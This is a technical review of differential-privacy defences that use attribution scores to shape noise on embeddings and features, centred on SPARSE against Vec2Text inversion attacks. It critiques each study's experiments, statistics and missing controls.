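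The classifier also learns to detect whether a sensitive word is present, whereas an attacker wants to know which word it is. In the main experiments a concept covers a set of words, and STS12 contains 123 distinct sensitive names. The dimensions that indicate the presence of some city may not be the ones that distinguish Paris from Rome. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which the classifier can use as a clue.

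### Turning scores into noise

SPARSE adds noise with the Mahalanobis mechanism, which changes how the Laplace mechanism measures the length of the noise vector z. The density is

f(z) ∝ exp(−ε‖z‖_M), where ‖z‖_M = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

When Σ is diagonal, this length is the square root of the sum of zᵢ²/Σᵢᵢ. A large Σᵢᵢ makes large noise values in dimension i more likely, because they add less to the length. If Σ is the identity matrix, the mechanism is the ordinary isotropic one. Tsai and colleagues prove that the mechanism satisfies metric local differential privacy when the distance between inputs is measured by this same length.

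For the covariance, SPARSE uses

Σ = diag(m₁ + 10⁻⁶, …, mₙ + 10⁻⁶),

multiplied by a constant that makes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) equal to n. Adding 10⁻⁶ keeps every entry above zero, because otherwise Σ would have no inverse. The sampling algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a vector N of n independent standard normal numbers.
2. Divide N by its length to get a random direction X.
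3. Draw a number Y from a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε.
4. Compute Z = Y·Σ^(1/2)X, which for a diagonal Σ means multiplying each coordinate of YX by the square root of its entry in Σ.
5. Release φ(x) + Z.

The first three steps produce isotropic Laplace noise, and the fourth stretches it. Sampling the stretched noise took 48 microseconds per text, only 8 more than sampling isotropic noise.

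The sampling steps and the trace rule match an earlier mechanism, which Tsai and colleagues don't cite. In *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) added noise to word embeddings and replaced each word with the one nearest to the noisy vector. They computed Σ from the covariance of the vocabulary's embeddings, so that rare words with few neighbours would be more likely to change. Their Σ ignored which words were sensitive, but it could have off-diagonal entries and so stretch the noise in any direction. They also mixed it with the identity matrix, which can keep a fair amount of noise in every direction. In SPARSE, by contrast, a dimension with a mask value of 0 gets noise with a thousandth of the standard deviation of a dimension with a value of 1.

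The trace rule keeps the total amount of noise the same whatever the scores are. Since X points in a uniformly random direction, Xᵢ² averages 1/n, and for this gamma distribution Y² averages n(n + 1)/ε². Therefore

E[Zᵢ²] = Σᵢᵢ(n + 1)/ε²,
E‖Z‖² = trace(Σ)·(n + 1)/ε² = n(n + 1)/ε².

The identity matrix also has trace n, so isotropic noise has the same expected squared length.

In the four-dimensional example used earlier to explain IG, the zero baseline gave scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. These add up to 3, so the scaling constant is 4/3, and the diagonal of Σ is 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and almost 0. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension at ε = 10.

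| Scores | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Expected squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0.0003 | 0.365 | 0.258 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

The last row uses the scores from the baseline (2, 0, 0, 0), which leave dimension 1 with practically no noise.

Sparing a quarter of the dimensions raises the noise in the rest by only 15%. If 77 of 768 dimensions received all the noise, the standard deviation in each would be about 3.2 times the isotropic level. The defence therefore moves the noise without shortening the noise vector, so any gain in utility has to come from moving it to dimensions that matter less for the task.

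Concentrating the noise has a separate drawback for similarity scores. If both embeddings carry independent noise, their dot product includes the dot product of the two noise vectors. The variance of that term is the sum of the squared variances of the dimensions, 0.0100 in the first row of the table and 0.0133 in the second. For a fixed total variance, spreading the noise evenly gives the lowest possible value, and putting it all on a tenth of the dimensions gives ten times as much. The noisy dimensions would have to contribute very little to similarity to offset this increase.

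### Replacing the mask with IG scores

SPARSE-WB, the white-box variant, uses IG scores from the attack model in Σ in place of the mask values. The sampling algorithm stays the same. Since the scores set the variance, a dimension with four times the score of another gets noise with twice the standard deviation.

Mask values never exceed 1, but IG scores have no upper limit, so a few dimensions with extreme scores could receive most of the noise. The paper does not specify the baseline, the number of steps or the rule for negative scores. It also does not specify whether each text gets its own scores or all texts containing a given word share an average.

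IG shows how one attack model uses the embedding. Tsai and colleagues overstate this when they present SPARSE-WB as an empirical upper bound on what the defence could do with perfect knowledge of the sensitive dimensions.

### Results on STS12 and FIQA

In the main experiments, Tsai and colleagues attacked GTR-base embeddings with Vec2Text. They fine-tuned the attack for 50 epochs on noisy embeddings, separately for isotropic noise, SPARSE, and a third mechanism that performed almost exactly like isotropic noise. The attack on SPARSE had therefore adapted to its noise. The description of the fine-tuning doesn't mention SPARSE-WB, so the attack on SPARSE-WB may not have adapted.

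STS12 measures agreement with human judgments of sentence similarity. FIQA measures search quality on financial questions, using NDCG@10 times 100. Without noise, leakage is 60.09% on STS12 and 77.35% on FIQA, and utility is 74.25 on STS12 and 33.56 on FIQA.

| Dataset | ε | Leakage (%): isotropic | Mask | IG | Utility: isotropic | Mask | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 5 | 7.36 | 4.34 | 1.43 | 29.28 | 34.12 | 40.92 |
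| STS12 | 10 | 22.34 | 19.31 | 12.01 | 60.72 | 65.27 | 67.45 |
| STS12 | 20 | 38.17 | 36.98 | 33.67 | 72.47 | 73.25 | 74.01 |
| STS12 | 40 | 48.48 | 47.54 | 47.13 | 73.98 | 74.15 | 74.10 |
| FIQA | 5 | 12.56 | 8.48 | 3.03 | 10.64 | 14.87 | 14.58 |
| FIQA | 10 | 35.17 | 31.62 | 22.35 | 21.74 | 23.45 | 26.46 |
| FIQA | 20 | 55.69 | 53.41 | 51.27 | 32.22 | 32.65 | 32.87 |
| FIQA | 40 | 68.85 | 68.13 | 67.92 | 33.50 | 33.85 | 33.58 |

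On STS12 at ε = 10, IG-guided noise leaks slightly more than half as much as isotropic noise and has higher utility. On both STS12 and FIQA, the learned mask achieves about 30% of the reduction in leakage that IG-guided noise achieves. The mask's three-point advantage over isotropic noise on STS12 is modest given that the isotropic result had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs. The IG results have no reported standard deviations.

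The advantage over isotropic noise looks larger when the defences are compared at equal utility. Interpolating between the rows gives an estimate of what isotropic noise would leak at each defence's utility. On STS12, it would leak about 31% of the sensitive words at IG's utility of 67.45, compared with 12% for IG, and about 28% at the mask's utility, compared with 19% for the mask. On FIQA, it would leak about 44% at IG's utility, compared with 22% for IG.

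At ε = 40 the three defences are almost indistinguishable. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the mask approximates white-box knowledge well because SPARSE comes close to SPARSE-WB at ε = 20 and above. But isotropic noise comes nearly as close at those values, so the similarity is weak evidence of the mask's quality.

The shrinking gap would be hard to explain if IG had found a small set of dimensions that the attack depends on. If a tenth of the dimensions held all the information the attack needs and received all the noise, each would get ten times the isotropic variance. Noise at ε = 40 would then protect as well as isotropic noise at ε = 13, with leakage of about 27%. The observed leakage is 47%, the same as for isotropic noise at an ε of about 36. Either the scores spread the noise over much of the embedding, or the attack could still recover the words from dimensions with little noise.

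Leakage fell to 1.43% at ε = 5. If the attack had adapted to the noise, this result favours a wide spread, because the attack should have recovered more if many informative dimensions had stayed nearly clean. If it had not adapted, it may have failed only because the inputs were unlike its training data. A histogram of the IG scores and confirmation that the attack was retrained would help decide between these explanations.

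### Results on other data

Tsai and colleagues tested the mask, but not IG, on four more datasets. At ε = 10, the gains were often larger than on STS12.

| Dataset | Leakage (%): isotropic | Mask | Utility: isotropic | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSB | 53.79 | 32.39 | 71.87 | 76.14 |
| STS14 | 4.04 | 2.41 | 70.28 | 74.44 |
| Quora | 57.44 | 33.67 | 70.04 | 82.19 |
| NFCorpus | 29.73 | 12.16 | 27.31 | 29.61 |

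The number of distinct sensitive words doesn't explain the differences, since NFCorpus has 13 and STSB has 228.

With weaker noise on STS14, the mask increased leakage. SPARSE leaked 9.46% of the words at ε = 20, compared with 8.64% for isotropic noise, 14.70% compared with 11.22% at ε = 30, and 16.12% compared with 13.67% at ε = 40. Utility differed by no more than 0.2 points, and the attack was more confident in the correct words under SPARSE. The differences in leakage are small, and only 22% of the words leaked without any noise, but these results contradict the paper's statement that SPARSE did better at every noise level and on every dataset. Guided noise can evidently protect less well than unguided noise, which is expected when the scores miss some of the dimensions an attack can use.

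On the clinical notes at ε = 10, SPARSE lowered leakage of the patient's sex to 28%, compared with 43% with isotropic noise. The differences were smaller for diseases (18% against 23%) and ages (29% against 32%). The study's only check of utility on these notes was a comparison of two reconstructed sentences with the originals.

One of the two sentences describes a man with coronary disease and a past heart attack, and the protected word was "coronary". From the SPARSE embedding, Vec2Text reconstructed "an active male with myocardial infarction, congestive heart disease". Tsai and colleagues count this as a success because the word "coronary" is missing, but the reconstruction still reveals a heart condition. Their leakage measure counts only exact words, so it can miss the same fact stated in other words. Such cases are more likely when a defence preserves more of the unprotected meaning.

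The results also depend heavily on λ, the weight of the penalty on mask size. Tsai and colleagues tried five values and chose 0.001. With half that value, SPARSE leaked 25.83% on STS12 at ε = 10 and had a utility of 59.78, both worse than with isotropic noise. If they chose λ using results on the same data, the comparison is biased in favour of SPARSE.

Some results for other values of λ don't fit the described mechanism. With λ = 0.01, utility on STS12 was 43.25 at ε = 20 and 44.38 at ε = 40. The variance of the noise falls by a factor of four between those settings, so utility should rise towards its noise-free level of 74.25, whatever the mask. Something other than the noise seems to be keeping utility low.

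### Comparison with removing the words

A hospital could also mask or replace the sensitive words before embedding the text. Tsai and colleagues compared SPARSE with three ways of doing this: masking each word with an asterisk, replacing it with a random word, and replacing it with another word of the same kind. They scored each method by dividing the reduction in leakage by the loss of utility, and assumed that the three alternatives reduce leakage to zero. On STS12, SPARSE at ε = 20 scored 23, and the alternatives scored between 4 and 6.

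This ratio favors weak protection. SPARSE at ε = 40 would score about 125 because it loses only a tenth of a point of utility, even though it still leaks 48% of the words. Comparing the methods at similar utility reverses the result. Replacing each word with one of the same kind left a utility of 64.46 with leakage assumed to be zero, while SPARSE at ε = 10 had a utility of 65.27 with 19% leakage. Even SPARSE-WB needed ε = 5 to bring leakage close to zero, which left a utility of only 40.92.

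The assumption of zero leakage favors word removal, because context can reveal a missing word. Removal also changes the text permanently, whereas a data owner could use different noisy embeddings for different recipients. But SPARSE also needs a list of sensitive words, so a user who can run it could usually remove those words instead.

### Evidence for privacy neurons

Tsai and colleagues call the dimensions that hold sensitive information "privacy neurons", and support the idea with the pilot test described at the start. For dimension i, they define the sensitivity

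Δᵢ = max |φ(s⁺)ᵢ − φ(s⁻)ᵢ|,

where s⁺ is a sentence with a sensitive word and s⁻ a sentence without one. As printed, the maximum runs over all combinations of sentences, including unrelated ones, so Δᵢ would mostly reflect how much dimension i varies between texts. The values they report make more sense if they compared each sentence only with its own shortened copy.

The value was 0.04 for the top tenth of dimensions ranked by Δᵢ and nearly zero for the bottom tenth. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to fall on one side of zero, gave a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ for this gap.

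This test is circular, because it compares the two groups on the same quantity that defined them. Each of the 77 dimensions in the top group necessarily has a higher value than each of the 77 in the bottom group, so all the paired differences have the same sign. The exact version of the test then gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for any 768 different numbers split this way. Ranking the dimensions on half of the sentences and measuring sensitivity on the other half would avoid this problem.

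Masks for single words provide better evidence. When Tsai and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of several words, related words such as the days of the week tended to share their five highest-scoring dimensions. Random masks would rarely overlap like this, so the trained masks must reflect something systematic about the words. But the overlap doesn't show that the original axes are special, because deleting "Tuesday" and deleting "Wednesday" probably move an embedding in similar directions, and the masks would then overlap in any set of axes.

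In the most informative test, Tsai and colleagues checked whether protecting one word also protects others. They applied the mask for a target word and measured how much leakage fell for that word, for words with similar meanings and for unrelated words. The table gives the reduction relative to unprotected embeddings at ε = 10.

| Group | Target word (%) | Similar words (%) | Unrelated words (%) |
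|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 76.2 | 46.2 | 11.7 |
| Months | 72.5 | 42.8 | 12.6 |
| Cities | 70.2 | 39.8 | 14.7 |
| Countries | 64.3 | 36.2 | 29.1 |
| Gender terms | 61.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |

For unrelated words, the noise follows a mask made for a different target. The trace rule keeps the total amount of noise the same, but leakage falls far less. This is evidence that the learned masks locate something specific to the target, and that different words depend on partly different dimensions. It is in some tension with the finding that sentence embeddings remain useful after losing most of their dimensions, though search may tolerate losses that would prevent someone from recovering an exact word.

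Isotropic noise at the same ε lowered leakage on STS12 by 63%, which is within the range for target words. The two tests may have used different words, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SPARSE protects target words only slightly better than isotropic noise does and mainly helps by leaving unrelated words more readable. That would explain its higher utility, but it would also mean that any private fact missing from the user's list gets much less protection than it would from isotropic noise.

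### Missing controls

The spillover test used learned masks, and the study has no equivalent test for IG. The simplest control would shuffle the IG scores among the dimensions before computing Σ. Shuffling keeps the same mixture of large and small variances and the same total noise, so any difference between the shuffled and original versions must come from which dimensions get more noise. Without this control, some of the improvement at ε = 10 could come from the noise being uneven. This is plausible because, in the tests on privacy neurons, deleting random neurons produced a third or more of the effect of deleting the chosen ones.

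Tsai and colleagues also didn't measure how far the mask and the IG scores agree. The mask is trained on pairs of sentences and the IG scores are computed from an attack model, so a rank correlation between them would show whether two quite different methods identify the same dimensions. Their similar results at high ε don't show this, because isotropic noise does about as well there.

The paper reports results for SPARSE-WB only against Vec2Text, the attack used to compute its scores, although it tests the main version of SPARSE against two other attacks. A defender can't know which attack an adversary will use, so it would be more useful to measure leakage to an attack that wasn't used to compute the scores.

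They also did not try an attack that explicitly uses Σ. An attacker who knows Σ can rank candidate texts by a distance that gives little weight to the noisiest dimensions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested such an attack on the internal vectors of a language model. Noise shaped by direction had cut a simpler attack's success rate to 7%, compared with at least 93% for other kinds of noise with a similar loss of utility. The attack that used Σ had a success rate of 100% against the directional noise.

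Repeating the experiment would be difficult. The sampling algorithm as printed produces noise vectors far too long for embeddings of length 1, so another team would have to guess how Tsai and colleagues scaled the embeddings or the noise. The team would also have to guess the settings for IG.

The code would answer most of these questions. The paper promises a public release soon, but the ICLR listing links to no code, and an online summary of the paper by Tsai and colleagues still listed none in June 2026. No independent replication seems to have appeared either.

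## Other defences that turn importance scores into noise

SPARSE, the defence by Tsai and colleagues, adds noise to the dimensions that expose a sensitive word. Many other defences based on importance scores instead measure how much each dimension matters to a useful task, such as recognising an image, and add the most noise to the low-scoring dimensions. An attribution method such as IG can serve either purpose, with high-scoring dimensions getting more noise when the target function is an attack model and less when it is a task model.

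### Two opposite rules

Suppose a four-dimensional embedding of a hospital note holds three independent facts, each coded as +1 or −1. Dimension 1 records whether the patient is intubated, dimension 2 whether the patient has pneumonia, and dimension 3 whether the note comes from a surgical ward. Dimension 4 holds nothing of interest. The intubation and pneumonia facts are private, and the hospital's search engine uses the pneumonia and ward facts. The defender can add noise with a total variance of 4. The table shows how often someone who reads the noisy embedding gets each fact right.

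| Where the noise goes | Intubated (private) | Pneumonia (private, used by search) | Surgical ward (used by search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all four dimensions | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| On dimensions that reveal private facts (1 and 2) | 76% | 76% | 100% |
| On dimensions that search does not use (1 and 4) | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The two rules give the same result for dimensions 1 and 3 but differ on dimension 2. The attacker and the search engine both use the value of dimension 2, so any noise that hides pneumonia from one also hides it from the other. The second rule protects the search engine but leaves the diagnosis fully exposed, and it wastes half its noise on dimension 4.

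Attribution suits the second rule better. IG measures which dimensions a given model uses, which is what a defender needs to know to keep one fixed task model working. If the embedding holds a second copy of a fact and the task model ignores it, adding noise to that copy doesn't affect the model's performance. Under the first rule, an ignored copy weakens the defence because an attacker could still recover the fact from it.

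Under the first rule, errors in the scores leave private facts exposed, and the defender may never find out. Under the second rule, they make the embedding less useful, which the defender can measure before release. But the second rule doesn't target any particular private fact, so the protection of each one depends on how much noise happens to reach it.

### The Adaptive Laplace Mechanism

Phan, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism*, were early users of the second rule. They wanted to protect the records in a training set, not a stored embedding. Their adversary sees a finished image classifier and tries to learn something about one of the images that went into it. The method has five steps:

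1. Train an ordinary classifier on the private images, without noise.
2. Score every pixel of every image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Average each pixel's scores over the training set, and add Laplace noise to the averages.
3. Divide the privacy budget among the pixels in proportion to their noisy average scores.
4. Add Laplace noise to each pixel of the training images, on a scale inversely proportional to that pixel's share of the budget.
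5. Train a new network on the noisy images, with further noise in the parts of the loss function that depend on the labels.

If R̄ⱼ is the noisy average score of pixel j, d the number of pixels and ε₂ the budget for this stage, step 3 sets

εⱼ = ε₂ · d · |R̄ⱼ| / Σₖ |R̄ₖ|.

If four pixels have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, they get budgets of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 times ε₂. The standard deviations of their noise are then 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 times what they would be with equal shares. In units of one pixel's variance under equal shares, the variances add up to 9.25 instead of 4. Uneven scores increase the total noise because this mechanism fixes the total budget, whereas SPARSE fixes the total variance and redistributes it.

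LRP scores can be negative. Phan and colleagues rescale the scores of each image so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of −1, 0 and 1, for example, become 0, 0.5 and 1. A pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class therefore gets the lowest score and the most noise, while a pixel with no influence gets a higher score and less noise. The classifier relies more on the first pixel, so a method that tries to keep the classifier accurate should add less noise to that pixel than to the second.

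To measure how much the scores helped, Phan and colleagues also tested the same mechanism with identical noise on every pixel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the guided version reached 90.2% accuracy at ε = 0.25 and the unguided version 88.5%. The standard method for training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients at every step, reached 82.1%. The relevance scores therefore accounted for less than two points of the eight-point advantage over the standard method, and other parts of the design accounted for the rest. Across the privacy budgets tested, guidance added an average of about 2% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

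These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original misreported the models' configurations and used a weaker implementation of the standard method.

Digits are an easy case because the image margins are blank in nearly every example, and even a crude score would be enough to identify them. But the gain was larger on CIFAR-10, where the photographs have no such margins, so the scores seem to have captured more than blank margins.

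### From importance to an amount of noise

*Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) applies the same rule to spectrograms of radio signals, from which a classifier can recognise what a person is doing. Each point's score is the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss at that point, and points with higher scores get less noise. If no classifier is available, the data owner can use prior knowledge instead, for instance by protecting the frequency band in which breathing shows up. The importance map depends on the private recording, so the owner keeps the map on the device.

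*Feature-Aware Anisotropic Local Differential Privacy for Utility-Preserving Graph Representation Learning* (2026) is closer to the case of text because its method, FI-LDP, scores the coordinates of a learned embedding, though the data come from metal 3D printing. Importance falls steeply over the first few coordinates and then levels off. At ε = 2, FI-LDP adds less noise to those few coordinates than a uniform mechanism would, and more to the rest. The paper presents a plot of this pattern as evidence that the allocation caused the performance gains, but the plot only confirms that the algorithm followed its formula. Comparing FI-LDP with a version that shuffles the scores among the coordinates would test that claim.

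Even with good scores, a defender has to decide how steeply the noise should fall as importance rises. *CANAL* (2026), a method for medical image segmentation, treats this as an optimisation problem. It adds Gaussian noise to the channels of a network's internal feature maps. If the noise in one channel has variance σ², the expected squared change in the task loss is roughly σ² times the sum of the squared gradients in that channel. *CANAL* therefore uses the average squared gradient s as the channel's importance, and chooses the variances that minimise Σ s·σ² within a fixed privacy budget.

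For Gaussian noise, a channel's privacy loss is usually inversely proportional to the noise variance. If all channels have the same range, the best variance is then proportional to 1/√s. A channel with four times the gradient gets a quarter of the variance, whereas the Adaptive Laplace Mechanism would give a pixel with four times the relevance a sixteenth of the variance.

The derivation also shows a mismatch between IG and the second rule. IG scores depend on the whole path from the baseline, but the harm done by a little noise depends only on the gradient near the embedding. The earlier four-dimensional example used F(e) = e₁·e₂ + 2·e₃, the embedding (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and a zero baseline. The IG scores were 1, 1, 1 and 0, but the squared gradients at the embedding are 1, 4, 4 and 0. Noise on dimension 2 therefore adds four times as much variance to F as the same noise on dimension 1, although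 their IG scores are equal.

### Noise along directions instead of dimensions

All these methods score one coordinate at a time, so rotating the axes can change where the noise goes. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, avoid this by scoring directions. They assume that the data owner is releasing a feature vector for a known task, and that a public model for that task is available. The method works as follows:

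1. Compute the public model's Jacobian Jᵢ (its matrix of derivatives) at each of N public examples, stack the results, and form the matrix Ω = (1/N) Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of Ω. These are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue γ of each is the average squared effect on the model of a small step along it.
3. Give each direction a noise factor proportional to γ^(−1/3), with an upper limit for directions that have almost no effect.
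4. Rotate the private vector onto these directions and divide each coordinate by its noise factor. If the result is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to that limit.
5. Apply an ordinary differentially private mechanism, multiply each coordinate by its noise factor again, and rotate back.

Step 1 squares the derivatives, so effects with opposite signs in different examples add up instead of cancelling. The power of one third comes from minimising the total disturbance Σ γ·(noise factor)² while holding the sum of the inverse factors constant. A direction with eight times the eigenvalue therefore gets noise with half the standard deviation.

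The earlier rotation example shows how this removes the dependence on axes. Its function, F(e) = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2, responds only to movement along u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and per-dimension scores led to isotropic noise. The matrix Ω has eigenvalue 1 along u and 0 in the other three directions. Suppose the upper limit on the noise factor is 2. The inverse factors must sum to 4, and the three unused directions contribute 0.5 each, so the factor along u is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The noise variance is then 0.16 along u and 4 in each of the other directions, compared with 1 in every direction for isotropic noise.

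In the original coordinates, the noise has a variance of 3.04 in every dimension and a covariance of −0.96 between every pair of dimensions. The negative covariances make the noise largely cancel when the model adds the four numbers. Rotating the axes first so that u becomes a coordinate produces the same noise, because the derivatives rotate with the axes.

Shrinking long vectors in step 4 is essential. Dividing by 0.4 stretches the data along u, so without a length limit the mechanism would need more isotropic noise to cover the wider range, and multiplying by 0.4 afterwards would only undo that increase. The limit distorts individual vectors, but in the photograph experiments tight limits gave the best accuracy because the reduction in noise outweighed the distortion.

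Ha and colleagues tested the method on artificially brightened photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Without noise, a small network classified each photograph from a 64-dimensional vector with 84% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows accuracy at ε = 7.5 with two underlying mechanisms, Laplace noise and PrivUnit2, which releases a random direction biased towards the true one.

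| Version | Laplace (%) | PrivUnit2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, with the same kind of length limit | 12.0 | 29.4 |
| Jacobian directions, without the final rescaling | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| Full method | 20.0 | 49.9 |
| Full method with random directions | 10.1 | 10.4 |

Guidance raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points for Laplace noise and 20 for PrivUnit2. The gain for Laplace noise has little practical value because the classifier was still right only one time in five. With PrivUnit2, guidance restored more than a third of the accuracy lost to noise.

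The last row is close to the shuffling control that the SPARSE experiments lack. It assigns the same noise factors to the wrong directions, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing, far below the accuracy with unguided noise. Using the directions along which the data vary most was equally bad. The drop probably exaggerates the importance of noise placement, because stretching and shrinking along the wrong directions also destroys content the classifier needs. Still, this is the clearest evidence from any of these methods that the scores themselves are useful.

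The method did better on a linear task, predicting a London household's average electricity use from the previous sixteen days. At ε = 10, it cut the typical error with Laplace noise from 0.89 to 0.14 kilowatt-hours per half-hour, compared with 0.07 without noise.

These experiments measure only usefulness. The study includes no attack, and protection comes from the differential privacy guarantee of the underlying mechanism. The method would help less in a general search engine, because any gain would depend on users' queries being concentrated in a few directions. For a dot product with a query vector q, the gradient is q itself, so Ω averages qqᵀ over the queries. If the queries are spread evenly over all directions, the eigenvalues are equal and the noise is isotropic again.

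### IDG-DP and radar recordings

Zakariyya, Tran and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two rules in *Differentially Private Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG-DP) for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition*. Without a camera, a radar in a patient's home can detect whether someone is walking, picking something up or drinking. But people move distinctively enough for the same recording to identify them. The researchers trained one network with two outputs, the activity and the person, and aimed to add noise to the features that matter more for identifying the person than for recognising the activity.

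They scored the features with integrated decision gradients (IDG), a variant of IG that gives more weight to the parts of the path where the model's output changes quickly. If the weight is proportional to the rate of change and averages 1 along the path, the scores in the four-dimensional example are 1.22, 1.22, 1 and 0. These add up to 3.44, but F changes by only 3, so this kind of weighting violates completeness unless one rescales the scores. Zakariyya and colleagues nevertheless list completeness among IDG's guarantees.

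The defence computes IDG scores for both outputs, averages them, compares the averages with a threshold of 0.00025, and adds Laplace noise with ε = 1.2 to the selected features. The paper's text describes adding stronger noise to features important for recognising the person, but its algorithm selects features whose average score is below the threshold. If the average covers both outputs, the algorithm adds noise to features that matter little to either one, contrary to the paper's stated aim.

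The researchers tested the defence with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a recording was part of the training data. The first attack in the table trains an attack model on the network's outputs. The second labels a recording a member whenever the network classifies it correctly. The third lets the attacker practise on ten substitute networks. The control adds Laplace noise at the same ε without attribution guidance.

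| Noise | Activity accuracy (%) | Trained attack (%) | Simple rule (%) | Substitute networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 57.5 | 72.2 | 64 |
| Unguided | 90.0 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 56 |
| Guided by IG | 93.3 | 50.0 | 68.9 | 44 |
| Guided by IDG | 96.7 | 52.5 | 67.8 | 40 |

Guided noise beats unguided noise in every column, but the dataset has only 90 recordings of ten people, with 30 held out for testing. IDG led to the correct activity for 29 of the test recordings, against 27 for unguided noise. Noise raised accuracy above that of the unprotected network, probably because it reduced overfitting on such a small training set.

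The attack results are weaker still:

- *Trained attack.* The reported precision and recall imply 40 recordings, 35 of them members. An attacker who always answered "member" would be right 87.5% of the time, and the difference between unguided noise and IDG is two recordings.
- *Simple rule.* These figures follow arithmetically from the activity accuracies, if the network classifies all 60 training recordings correctly. They add no separate evidence about privacy.
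- *Substitute networks.* Half of the 50 recordings were members, so an accuracy of 40% is below chance. An attacker who reversed every answer would be right 60% of the time, more often than against unguided noise. With so few recordings, neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

Against a fourth attack, which sees only the predicted labels, Zakariyya and colleagues report that guided and unguided noise performed about equally well.

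The defence was motivated by the risk that someone could identify a patient from the way they move, not by membership inference. At ε = 0.5, the noise reduced identification accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten people. It also reduced activity recognition accuracy to 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three activities. We would expect this from the pneumonia example if the same movements reveal both the person and the activity. None of the result tables gives identification accuracy at the chosen setting of ε = 1.2.

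### Learning the perturbation directly

A defender can also skip the ranking of dimensions and train a network to produce the perturbation. Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, did this for sentence embeddings. They first trained a logistic regression classifier to predict from an embedding whether its text contains personal information. For each embedding f, the defence then works as follows:

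1. A network proposes a random perturbation δ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on f.
2. A second network produces a direction v of length 1.
3. The defence removes the part of δ that lies along v and rescales the rest to a fixed length ε, which here is a distance and not a differential privacy budget.
4. The defence adds the result to f, and a reward guides further training of the proposal network.

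The reward is

−α·‖f′ − f‖ − β·p(f′) − γ·‖f′ − c‖,

where f′ is the perturbed embedding, p the classifier's probability of personal information, and c the centre of a cluster of other embeddings. The classifier plays the role that the target function plays in attribution, but training uses its output directly and never divides it among the dimensions. The first term has no effect, because step 3 makes the distance between f′ and f equal to ε every time.

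The role of v is unclear, because Tang and colleagues describe the perturbation as orthogonal to the embedding in some places and to "sensitive directions" in others. A perturbation orthogonal to a direction doesn't change the embedding's position along that direction, so if v pointed along the secret, an attacker could still read the secret exactly. However, v is unlikely to point along the secret, because the printed training rule gives the second network no signal from which to learn v. Removing one arbitrary direction out of 768 from the perturbation makes little difference.

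The experiments used Vec2Text as the attack and text classification as the task. The table compares classification accuracy at settings where both defences reduced the attack's reconstructions to near-gibberish.

| Dataset | No defence (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | TextCrafter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 95.5 | 65.0 | 76.0 |
| ADE (drug side effects) | 98.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.5 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
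| AG News | 86.0 | 63.5 | 74.5 |

TextCrafter kept 6 to 12 points more accuracy than isotropic Gaussian noise, with perturbations of similar length (2.5 against about 2.8). On SST-2, however, its F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, was lower (68 against 73). Measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap between the reconstruction and the original, it leaked slightly more than Gaussian noise on the first two datasets and slightly less on the other two.

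A learned perturbation can evidently do less damage than a random one of about the same size. The results don't show that the personal-information classifier was responsible, because Tang and colleagues never ran the defence without the classifier term. The pull towards the cluster centre alone might explain the advantage. They also didn't count how many names or other private details survived in the reconstructions, which the classifier term is supposed to reduce.

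Some methods change the noise while a model is still training. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and each adds noise to what it sends. *Towards Explainable Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning via Shapley Value-Guided Noise Injection* (2025) follows the first rule. Its method, FedSVA, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each data attribute contributes to the privacy risk, and adds more noise to attributes that contribute more. In an experiment with 100 clients, ten of which tried to learn about the others' data, FedSVA balanced accuracy and privacy better than four existing methods. But it also added much less noise than the constant-noise method, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of placing noise well from that of adding less. XCal-FL (2026) instead adjusts the noise during training according to the quality of the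 model's explanations.

### The methods side by side

The controls in the last column support different conclusions. Comparing guided with uniform noise tests the combined effect of scores, scaling and clipping. Only Ha and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions get the noise.

| Method | Score | Target function | Where most noise goes | What it protects | Unguided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
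| SPARSE | Learned mask | Detector of sensitive words | High scores | Text behind an embedding | Yes |
| SPARSE-WB | IG | Attack model's output | High scores | Text behind an embedding | Yes |
| Adaptive Laplace Mechanism | LRP | Image classifier's output | Low scores | Training records | Yes |
| FI-LDP | Importance of each coordinate | Prediction task | Low scores | Released embedding | Yes |
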